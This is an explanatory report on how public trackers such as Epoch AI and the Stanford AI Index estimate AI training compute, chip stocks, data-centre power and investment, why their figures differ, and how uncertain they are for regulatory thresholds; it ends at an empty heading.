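# How reliable are public estimates of AI computing power, data centres and investment as a basis for policy?

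## What is counted, who counts it and why the figures differ

Building a large artificial intelligence (AI) model takes a great deal of computation, specialised chips, buildings to house them, electricity and money. Governments use figures for all of these to set rules and plan power grids, but nobody measures any of them fully. AI companies and chip makers publish some figures and keep most private. Research institutes, universities, data firms and public agencies estimate the missing figures from technical papers, earnings calls, building permits, satellite photographs and press reports. A tracker is an organisation or database that regularly publishes such estimates.

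Different figures serve different decisions. Regulators use estimates of training compute, the total arithmetic used to make a model, to judge how many models fall under laws that apply above a set amount, and how many soon will. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European Union's threshold by the end of 2028; a regulator that plans for too few may lack the capacity to apply its own rules. Officials who write export controls want to know how many AI chips a rival country has. Grid operators and local authorities look at data-centre power, since one large site can draw as much as a city. Comparisons of investment between countries inform industrial policy. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9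 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but warned that the Chinese figure leaves out large state-initiated funds.

### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point, such as 3.7 × 1.2. AI chips often do a multiplication and an addition in one step, which *Estimation*, a description of the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI's method, counts as two FLOP. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures speed, while training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

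Totals such as 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, are hard to picture. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on low-precision (8-bit) numbers. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak speed, a share called utilization. At 40% utilization, a single H100 would take 400 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 of them would take about two weeks.

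Because chips differ in speed, trackers convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses rated speeds, but real performance also depends on other factors, such as memory.

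A watt is a rate of using electricity. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, about as much as a small microwave oven, or roughly 1,275 watts including its share of the server. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, enough for about 780 H100s with their servers, before cooling. The sites in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* range from under 50 MW, which would power a small city such as Albany, New York, to over 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW), which would power San Diego. The IT load is the power available to the computers alone. A facility's total power divided by its IT load is its power usage effectiveness (PUE). The 96 sites together have 15.1 GW for computers and 19.6 GW in all, a ratio of 1.3. These figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

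Adding total venture investment to total capital expenditure can count the same money twice. Venture investment is a form of equity investment in which a venture fund gives a private company money in return for a share of it. Capital expenditure is spending on things that last for years, such as the chips and buildings used for AI. If a company spends a venture fund's money on chips, that money appears in both totals. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres puts the cost of chips and buildings at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT load, including $26 billion for servers and networking.

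### The trackers

Epoch AI is the main public source on computing. It keeps separate databases of models, chips and data centres, the oldest of which is *Data on AI Models*. The Stanford AI Index gathers other people's data into one annual volume. OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, tracks venture deals and describes its method in *Preqin data*.

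Crunchbase, PitchBook and CB Insights are commercial databases of private companies and their funding. They publish summaries and sell the detail. PitchBook's *Q4 2024 AI & ML VC Trends*, for example, is part of a quarterly series. The usual authorities on electricity are the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California.

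| Tracker | What it counts | Raw material | Update cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models | Training compute, size and training data of AI models | Papers, press releases, news, and its own estimates where developers disclose nothing | Weekly search; major models usually within two weeks of release |
| Epoch AI, chips | AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei | Earnings reports, analysts' estimates, media reports | Figures by quarter, with revisions in between |
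| Epoch AI, data centres | Power, computing capacity and cost of large AI sites | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Rolling |
| Stanford HAI, AI Index | Models, chips, power, investment and much else | Epoch AI for computing, Quid for investment, Cloudscene for numbers of data centres | Yearly |
| OECD.AI | Venture deals in AI and data start-ups | Deals from Preqin, sorted by category and keyword | Periodic |
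| Crunchbase | Companies and funding rounds | Submissions from companies and investors, news | Continuous |
| PitchBook | Private-market deals | Filings, news, contact with companies and investors | Continuous; AI reports quarterly |
| CB Insights | Private-company deals | Filings, news, company submissions | Continuous; reports quarterly |
| IEA | Data-centre electricity worldwide, with projections | Equipment shipments, energy statistics, its own models | Periodic reports |
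| Lawrence Berkeley | Data-centre electricity in the United States | Shipments and installed stock of equipment | Irregular; reports in 2016 and 2024 |

Outsiders can check some of these estimates much more easily than others. Epoch AI makes its data free and explains its formulas. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm that several trackers rely on, also estimates data-centre activity from satellite images, but it sells that model to companies, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes.

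### Four reasons for disagreement

Published figures disagree for one or more of four reasons: they use different definitions, they differ in coverage, their data come from different dates, or at least one contains measurement error. The remedy depends on the cause. A reader can often adjust for a difference in definition with simple arithmetic, but correcting measurement error requires better evidence.

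Different definitions explain much of the disagreement between estimates. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 at 29.6 GW. In the same chart, the chips account for 11.8 GW, and a multiplier of about 2.5 adds servers, networking, cooling and everything else. Comparing the two figures as if they measured the same thing would suggest a disagreement where there is none. The reference points used to explain capacity also vary. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) described 10 GW as roughly twice what New York City consumes, while Epoch AI puts the city at 11 GW. The Decoder's comparison presumably uses average consumption over the year, while Epoch AI's figure is peak demand.

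The choice of unit can change a ranking too. By IT load, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's list is Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, at 1,037 MW, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 946 MW. By computing capacity, Colossus 2 comes first, with 1.11 million H100-equivalents, and New Carlisle third, with 0.82 million, because Colossus 2 has about 50% more computing capacity per megawatt. Estimates of growth also depend on the measure. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 2.6-fold in a year by 8-bit operations, but 4.6-fold by a new index that also includes memory and communication between chips.

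Figures for computing power also depend on whether they count what a developer uses or what it owns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* separates the two, and the difference is large for a company like Anthropic, which runs its models on Amazon's chips. For investment, the AI Index gives a "corporate" total of $581.7 billion for 2025, which includes mergers and acquisitions, and a "private" total of $344.7 billion. OECD.AI excludes mergers, reasoning that the money goes from one investor to another and never reaches the start-up.

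*Different coverage* means that two trackers agree on what to count but one finds more of it. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its data-centre list held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. The list is most likely to miss sites under 100 MW, of which there are many. Epoch AI's chip totals cover five designers and leave out smaller ones. The AI Index reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, while Epoch AI lists 96 worldwide, but most of that gap comes from different definitions rather than different coverage. The AI Index figure comes from Cloudscene's directory, which includes data centres of every kind and size, whereas Epoch AI lists only those with specialised AI hardware.

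Estimates that match in definition, coverage and date can still differ because of *measurement error*. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. The estimate was based on two large sites with an estimated 1.3 million chips between them, which were judged to make up about half the total. In March 2026, Epoch AI incorporated Amazon's own disclosures and cut the estimate to about 1.4 million, well below the bottom of the earlier range, according to the *Changelog* for its chip data.

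*Differences in the date of the data* matter more here than in most statistics because the quantities grow so fast. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The AI Index, published that April, gave a figure of 17.1 million from the same database. In the Index's chart, the total rises by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but by only 0.5 million in the fourth, which suggests that the fourth-quarter data were still incomplete when Stanford copied them. If the fourth quarter had matched the third, the total would have exceeded 20 million.

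Statisticians call each edition of a dataset a vintage, and a figure is hard to use if its vintage isn't given. Epoch AI adds old models as well as new ones to its database, so the count of notable models for a past year can change from one edition of the AI Index to the next.

The four reasons can be hard to tell apart in a real dispute. For 2025, the US Commerce Department put Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips at 200,000, while SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000. You et al. suspect that the gap comes from a difference in definition rather than a measurement error. The government may have counted only chips made with a supply chain entirely inside China, whereas Huawei had also been using imported parts.

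### Errors that multiply

Trackers usually state their errors as factors. "Within a factor of 3" means the true value may be anywhere from a third of the estimate to three times it. For an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the range is about 0.7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^25, so a model that seems clearly above a legal threshold of 10^25 could well be below it.

Factors suit these quantities because the estimates are themselves products. An analyst multiplies a number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the utilization, and getting any one of them wrong by half puts the answer wrong by half. Independent errors partly cancel. If two inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, the worst case is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, but the combined uncertainty is nearer 1.8, since both are unlikely to be far out in the same direction. (The sum runs on logarithms: square the two log errors, add them, take the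 root.)

Epoch AI sorts its model records into three classes by the width of their 90% interval, the range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, which rests on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training, is Speculative. For an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a Speculative interval would run from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26, nearly a thousandfold difference. Even for Confident records, the true value should fall outside the range in about ten cases out of a hundred. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the model data, the labels have had this meaning only since June 2024, so older copies of the dataset need separate handling.

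Uncertainty intervals can be misread in two ways. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for chip sales "span" a factor of about 2, which means the top is about twice the bottom, and the error either side of the middle is a factor nearer 1.4 or 1.5. Intervals of this kind also look lopsided when measured by subtraction, even if the ratios are similar. The 46% coverage of the data-centre list has a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, which extends 16 points down and 33 points up, but these are roughly similar factors of 1.5 down and 1.7 up.

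### One source under several names

Two estimates that agree are reassuring if different people reached them from different evidence. Averaging two independent estimates, each uncertain by a factor of 1.5, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.33. If one estimate is copied from the other, the uncertainty stays at a factor of 1.5, however many publications repeat the number.

Trackers often reuse one another's figures, usually with acknowledgement. Stanford's AI Index takes its charts of notable models, training compute, stocks of chips and data-centre power from Epoch AI, and Epoch AI lists the Index and the British government among those that cite its research. A briefing that cites both Epoch AI and the AI Index for a chip total is therefore relying on a single source.

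Investment figures pass through more sources. Stanford's come from Quid, a data-analysis firm, which takes its company records from the financial database Capital IQ and fills gaps with data from Crunchbase. Our World in Data's *Global corporate investment in AI* (2026) republishes the Stanford series in 2021 dollars, so the same estimate appears under a different name and with a lower total for 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for its indicators on AI companies also lists Crunchbase as a source of company descriptions.

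Epoch AI's own estimates also depend on each other. Its data-centre researchers use its chip data to infer which chips a site probably holds, while its original estimate of Amazon's chips used its data-centre data. Until the March 2026 revision, agreement between the two databases on Amazon was therefore partly circular. For Huawei's 910C chip, Epoch AI chose to base its 2025 figure of about 600,000 on SemiAnalysis's 653,000 rather than the brokerage Bernstein's 350,000, so its closeness to SemiAnalysis's figure is not independent confirmation.

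OECD.AI takes its data on deals from Preqin, a separate commercial database, so its totals come closer to an independent check on Quid's, provided the reader first removes mergers from Quid's totals.

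## How outsiders estimate a model's training compute

Few developers of leading AI models publish the number of operations used to train them. When one does, Epoch AI enters the figure in its database. Otherwise, its analysts can calculate the number from the model's design and training data, multiply the number of chips by their running time and speed, or infer the total from the model's scores on standard tests. They prefer the first method when they have enough information, because the hardware calculation usually involves guessing how much of the chips' maximum speed was used.

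### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers train it on text cut into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token the model makes a prediction (the forward pass), in which each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. A backward pass then works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction, at about twice the cost, or 4 FLOP. So:

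training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer goes through the data more than once, the tokens are counted again on each pass. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the fields in its model database, applies the formula to Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. Meta trained the model's 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens in a single pass, so the total is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

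The formula is a shortcut, and it works less well for some models than for others. For the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, Epoch AI adds up the operations layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. That model had 213 million parameters and saw 7.5 billion tokens in training, so the shortcut would give 9.6 × 10^18, over a third more. The main reason is that about 62 million of the parameters sit in lookup tables, which involve no multiplication. (Such tables are a much smaller part of a large modern model.)

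Estimates for mixture-of-experts models can be wrong by far more. These models contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them to process each token. The formula should therefore count only the active parameters, meaning those used for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to about 36 trillion training tokens. Using the total parameter count would give about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model well above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

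The larger of two models can take less compute to train. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion, but each uses only 17 billion of them (its active parameters) to process a token. Epoch AI estimates that training Maverick took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half of Scout's 4.1 × 10^24, presumably because Meta trained Maverick on fewer tokens.

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are mostly unavailable for the most advanced models. Thompson (2026), an independent analyst who keeps a table of more than 800 models, says leading labs began to keep details of design and training confidential in about 2023. The information they still release can be too vague to use. Epoch AI mentions developers who report "trillions" of data points or "months" of training.

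### Multiplying chips by time

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model itself:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the work that 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips would do in a day. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilization:

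2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI supplied the chip type and the chip-days. The utilization is Epoch AI's assumption, and at 50% the answer would be 1.35 × 10^22.

The number format is also an assumption. Chips can work with numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and they run faster but less precisely with fewer bits. Epoch AI guessed 16-bit because a large company trained the model in 2020. In another case, MedBERT's developers trained their medical language model for one week on a single V100 chip but didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised fast circuits. Those two unknowns alone could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4.

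The hardware method agrees well with counting when a model is well documented. For Llama 2-70B, Meta reported 1.72 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips. At the A100's 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP/s and 40% utilization, Epoch AI estimates 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, 8% below the count. But Llama 2 is one of the best-documented recent models. In November 2026, the database had a utilization figure for only 63 of its 3,731 models.

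Utilization has two definitions. One counts only the arithmetic that contributes to the finished model, and the other counts everything the chips did, including work that doesn't affect the model. Epoch AI prefers the narrower definition. The broader one gives an equal or higher compute total for the same run.

When a developer is secretive, outsiders have to estimate even the number of chips. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It based this partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. With 16-bit arithmetic, the low ends of both ranges and 30% utilization give about 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, while the high ends and 50% utilization give about 7 × 10^26. The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the realistic range is narrower, but still wide.

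When chip-hours are unknown, outsiders can estimate compute from the cost of training. For Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, Epoch AI combined the known training cost with a cloud provider's rental prices and got 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars", so its estimate was a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, with the top about nine times the bottom.

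### One model, two answers

Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, and the press reports that the run used 10,000 H100s for 30 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 1 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit.

| Method | Inputs | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 50 billion active parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 0.6 × 10^25 |
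| Hardware, 16-bit | 10,000 H100s, 30 days, 30–50% utilization | 0.8–1.3 × 10^25 |
| Hardware, 8-bit | The same | 1.5–2.6 × 10^25 |

A count of operations would put this model's training compute below 10^25. An estimate based on the chips could fall above or below that threshold assuming 16-bit arithmetic, and would be clearly above it assuming 8-bit.

For both sets of inputs to be right, utilization would have to be about 23% in 16-bit arithmetic or 12% in 8-bit. Both figures are below the usual range, but this could have an ordinary explanation. Some chips may have stood idle after faults, the 30 days may include test runs, or 10,000 may be the size of the whole cluster rather than the part used for this model. The count of 20 trillion tokens could also be too low, if it leaves out a later phase of training.

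The count is 6 × 10^24 FLOP whatever the number format, but the hardware estimate doubles if the chips ran in 8-bit, because they could then have done twice as many operations in the same 30 days. Counting is therefore the better method if the developer has published the numbers of parameters and training tokens, but it has no particular advantage if those are rumours too.

### Working back from test scores

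When little is known about either a model's design or its hardware, analysts can estimate its training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI collects scores for models whose compute it knows and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. For a model with unknown compute, it finds the model's score on the curve and reads off the corresponding compute. In its search for models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI took the median of these estimates across the available benchmarks.

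The result is roughly the compute a typical model would have needed to get those scores. A developer with better methods needs less, so the estimate depends on which models are used for the curve. Epoch AI used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because it expected the models it was estimating to be more efficient than Llama 3. It didn't use this method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, a later Google model, because progress since the comparison models would have made the estimate too high. It also left out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation while answering and so may score higher than their training compute would suggest.

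Epoch AI tested the method by removing models with known compute from the data one at a time and estimating each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The estimate for Qwen2.5-72B was 1.5 × 10^25, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, an error that would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold. With the whole Llama 3 family removed, the middle-sized Llama model would also have been wrongly put above the threshold, with an estimate of 2.0 × 10^25 instead of 6.3 × 10^24.

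Researchers who study how capability depends on compute have to leave such estimates out, as Epoch AI tells users of its data. A model whose compute was estimated from a fitted curve lies close to that curve by construction, so including it makes the relationship look tighter without adding evidence. Users can filter the database by estimation method.

The estimates are less of a problem for other questions. In a comparison of Chinese and non-Chinese models, Epoch AI imputed compute for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study measured how compute grew over time and didn't use test scores, so the estimates didn't make it circular. Including the 11 models didn't noticeably change the result. Epoch AI still kept these estimates out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most of its others.

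Image and video models often lack common benchmarks, so the reasoning behind their estimates is even looser. Epoch AI gave no specific estimate for OpenAI's Sora, but judged that it probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP because people preferred its videos to those of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than that amount, and because OpenAI had plenty of chips.

Analysts also combine methods. The developer of Inflection-2.5 reported using 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. But the previous model, Inflection-2, had used 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and scored lower, so Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 had used at least as much and entered 1.0 × 10^25. Whether Inflection-2.5 reaches the threshold therefore depends on Epoch AI's judgement.

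### What the total includes

Two analysts with perfect information could still publish different totals if they counted operations differently. Epoch AI doesn't weight operations by number format, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one, even though it handles less information. For older models that used whole-number arithmetic, it counts whole-number operations instead.

A model's estimated training compute also includes the compute used to train any base model, an existing model that the developer built on. This makes sense for a single model, but adding up the estimates for related models can count the same compute twice. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier V3 model further. Epoch AI lists V3 at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and R1 at 3.5 × 10^24. Adding the two gives 6.8 × 10^24, but DeepSeek needed only about 3.5 × 10^24 for both. Epoch AI's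 *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) therefore treats V3 and R1 as one model. A regulator who counts each released version separately would count more models from the same data.

Epoch AI defines its main compute figure as initial training plus fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. Fine-tuning compute also has its own column, so adding the two columns could count the same work twice. This could affect only the 260 records, out of 3,731, that have a fine-tuning figure.

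Experiments are the largest item that estimates of training compute exclude. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) counts only the final training run, and notes that if experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending before going public, which allowed Epoch AI to compare it with their published models. Final training runs made up a minority of research compute at both companies and at the third company compared. A model's training compute is therefore a poor guide to the resources needed to create it from scratch.

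Estimates are increasingly complicated by post-training, the work done after the main phase of training on general data, such as practice at solving problems. According to Epoch AI, until about September 2024 most language models took 100 times as much compute in the main phase as in post-training, so an analyst could ignore post-training. That changed with reasoning models. For OpenAI's o-series, Epoch AI assumed that post-training added between 1% and 30% to the compute of the base model, which an analyst misses by applying the formula only to the main phase.

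When a small model is trained on synthetic data written by a large one, it benefits from the large model's training. There is no agreement on whether the compute used for that training should count towards the small model's total, and Epoch AI raises the question without answering it. Laws set their own rules on what to include, so a tracker's total may not be the legally relevant one.

### What the confidence labels cover

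For an estimate of exactly 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's three confidence labels work out as follows.

| Label | Error either way | 90% interval (FLOP) | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3× | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 | Reported figures, or only utilization assumed |
| Likely | 10× | 10^24 to 10^26 | Further details missing, such as number format |
| Speculative | 31× | 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^26 | Plausible ranges for hardware and training time |

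Analysts assign the label based on which inputs they had to assume and how far off each assumption could be. Epoch AI explains that a record stays in the Confident class if they had to guess only utilization, because the usual range of 30 to 50% is much narrower than the factor of 3 that the class allows. The missing details for MedBERT could move it to Likely. The labels are therefore broad, and an individual estimate may be much more accurate than its label suggests.

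A label also applies to the whole record and describes the most uncertain of three fields: training compute, number of parameters and size of the training data. If a developer publishes its compute but is vague about its data, the record could be labelled Likely because of the data, and a reader would overestimate the error in the compute. This may not happen often, since Epoch AI notes that compute is typically the most uncertain of the three.

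Empty fields are a bigger problem, because the label covers only the fields that have a value. A record can be labelled Confident even if it has no compute estimate. In an August 2026 table of language models, Epoch AI labelled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Confident and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Likely, but gave no compute figure for either.

The labels aren't always consistent. GPT-4 is labelled Speculative in Epoch AI's documentation but Likely in the August 2026 table. The lower limit for its estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is about 7 × 10^23 under the first label and 2 × 10^24 under the second. Both limits are well below the European threshold, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 exceeds it under either label.

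Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* defined its confidence labels only in words before they were tied to intervals. "Confident" meant that the developer or another source had reported all the inputs, and "Speculative" meant that the estimate involved several assumptions that could be wrong.

### Models with no estimate

In November 2026, Epoch AI had a training compute figure for 1,429 of the 3,731 models it tracked, or 38%. Many of the others are small or obscure, so the share among the most advanced models matters more for policy.

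Epoch AI's own "frontier" category can't be used to calculate that share. Epoch defines frontier models as those in the top 5 by training compute at release (or the top 10, on another of its pages). A model without a compute estimate can't be ranked, so nearly every model in the category has one, however little developers disclose.

The August 2026 table gives a better picture, because Epoch AI built it around test scores. Of its roughly 30 models released in 2026, only two have a compute figure: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Both figures are labelled Likely, and both models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. The DeepSeek-V4-Pro figure is 3% below the European threshold, with an interval that extends a factor of 10 in either direction.

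That table has no compute figure for any GPT, Claude or Gemini model from 2026. The newest closed models from American companies with a figure are xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), at 5.0 × 10^26, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025), at 6.6 × 10^25. Both estimates are labelled Speculative. Some figures may be missing only because Epoch AI hadn't yet reviewed several of the newest records. But it had already given GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a confidence label without a compute figure.

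An outside audit found the same pattern. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 selected models and found compute figures for all 35 open-weight models but only 8 of the 27 closed ones, and for none of the closed models from 2026. Costa chose the sample partly for the records that the analysis needed, which probably helps explain why every open-weight model had a figure. Epoch AI's table has no figure for some open-weight models, such as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.6.

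The problem existed before 2026 but was milder. Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models from 2023, of which 44 had known compute. Costa argues that analysts shouldn't treat the missing values as random, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open. A trend fitted to the available figures increasingly describes the developers that publish, and most of them don't build the largest models.

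Even a list made specifically to find large models relies mostly on imprecise estimates. In mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models that it believed had reached 10^25 FLOP of training compute. It rated nine of the estimates high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative, and eight of the speculative entries had no figure. It thought another 22 models were below the threshold but could not confidently rule them out.

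### Second opinions

Few organisations other than Epoch AI estimate training compute, and most of the figures published elsewhere come from Epoch AI. Costa's audit, for example, uses compute values from Epoch AI, from Our World in Data's version of the same series and, in some cases, from developers' release reports.

Leaked data offer a partial check on Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, cites a SemiAnalysis analysis of the leak, which suggests that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At 30 to 50% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, that gives 1.8 × 10^25 to 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is within this range, but it is also second-hand, so both estimates may come from the same leak.

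Thompson's table could provide another comparison, because it lists estimates of the two inputs to the counting formula, parameters and training tokens, for closed models. Thompson points to cases in which a lab later confirmed an estimate, but a few confirmed cases aren't enough to determine how often the others are wrong. To use the formula, an outsider would also need to know how many of the parameters are active.

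Epoch AI's own revisions are more informative. The table below compares its list from mid-2025 with its table from August 2026.

| Model | Mid-2025 (FLOP) | August 2026 (FLOP) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | Down 25% |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | No figure | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | No figure | – |
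| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Down 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Up nearly sixfold |

Most of the changes are small compared with the stated uncertainty, but GPT-4.5 is the exception. Its earlier figure apparently came from benchmark scores, while the later one is in the middle of the range implied by estimates of its chips and training time. The revision is slightly larger than a factor of 5, which was the upper end of the errors found in tests of the benchmark method. It also moves GPT-4.5 across 10^26 FLOP, a threshold in some laws.

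All of these comparisons set one outside estimate against another. Only the developers know the true figures.

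## What happened when developers disclosed their compute

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a figure to check their estimates against when it stated that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The statement appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay mainly about whether developers should use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training, to set common limits on AI progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed such limits two weeks earlier and published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the same data for Claude and set out the case for and against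 the limits. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, repeated the compute statement on X and added that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

### A ceiling for most models

Anthropic disclosed only that a majority of its released models used less than 10^26 operations and that many used "considerably less", which could mean 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^24. It didn't say which models were below the threshold or publish a compute total for any model.

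McCandlish's statement was about most Claude models released that year, according to Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong. Nesov was replying to a post there, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which took the statement to mean that Anthropic's frontier models mostly use no more than 10^26 FLOP. The models McCandlish described include some frontier models, but the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could all be above that level, and Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably is too.

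A rough count supports Nesov's reading. The 2026 models that Nesov and 机器之心 mention include four from the Mythos and Fable line (Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2) and seven smaller ones (Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5.0 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5). If the first four and Opus 5.5 each took more than 10^26 FLOP, six of the eleven would still be below that threshold. The phrase about pushing the frontier doesn't rule this out, because an Opus model could have been the best available when it came out early in the year. The statement also covers only released models, while Kaplan's charts include three internal ones from August, September and November 2026.

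The accounting method is mostly unknown. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. That removes one large ambiguity, but Anthropic didn't specify the number format or whether the total includes the compute used to write synthetic training data. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the outputs of the larger Mythos 5, in which case much of the compute behind it may be counted in Mythos 5's total. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic continues training older models and releases the results under new names. Anthropic hasn't published a rule for whether Fable 5.2's total would then include all the compute used for Fable 5.

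The loss figures are precise, but they can't be converted into compute. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.248 for Fable 5.1 and 0.243 for Opus 5.5, where lower is better. Opus is the smaller model line, yet Opus 5.5, released a month later, predicted text better. Better data or methods can lower the loss without more compute, and an outsider can't tell how much of an improvement came from each.

### Where Nesov's estimate went wrong

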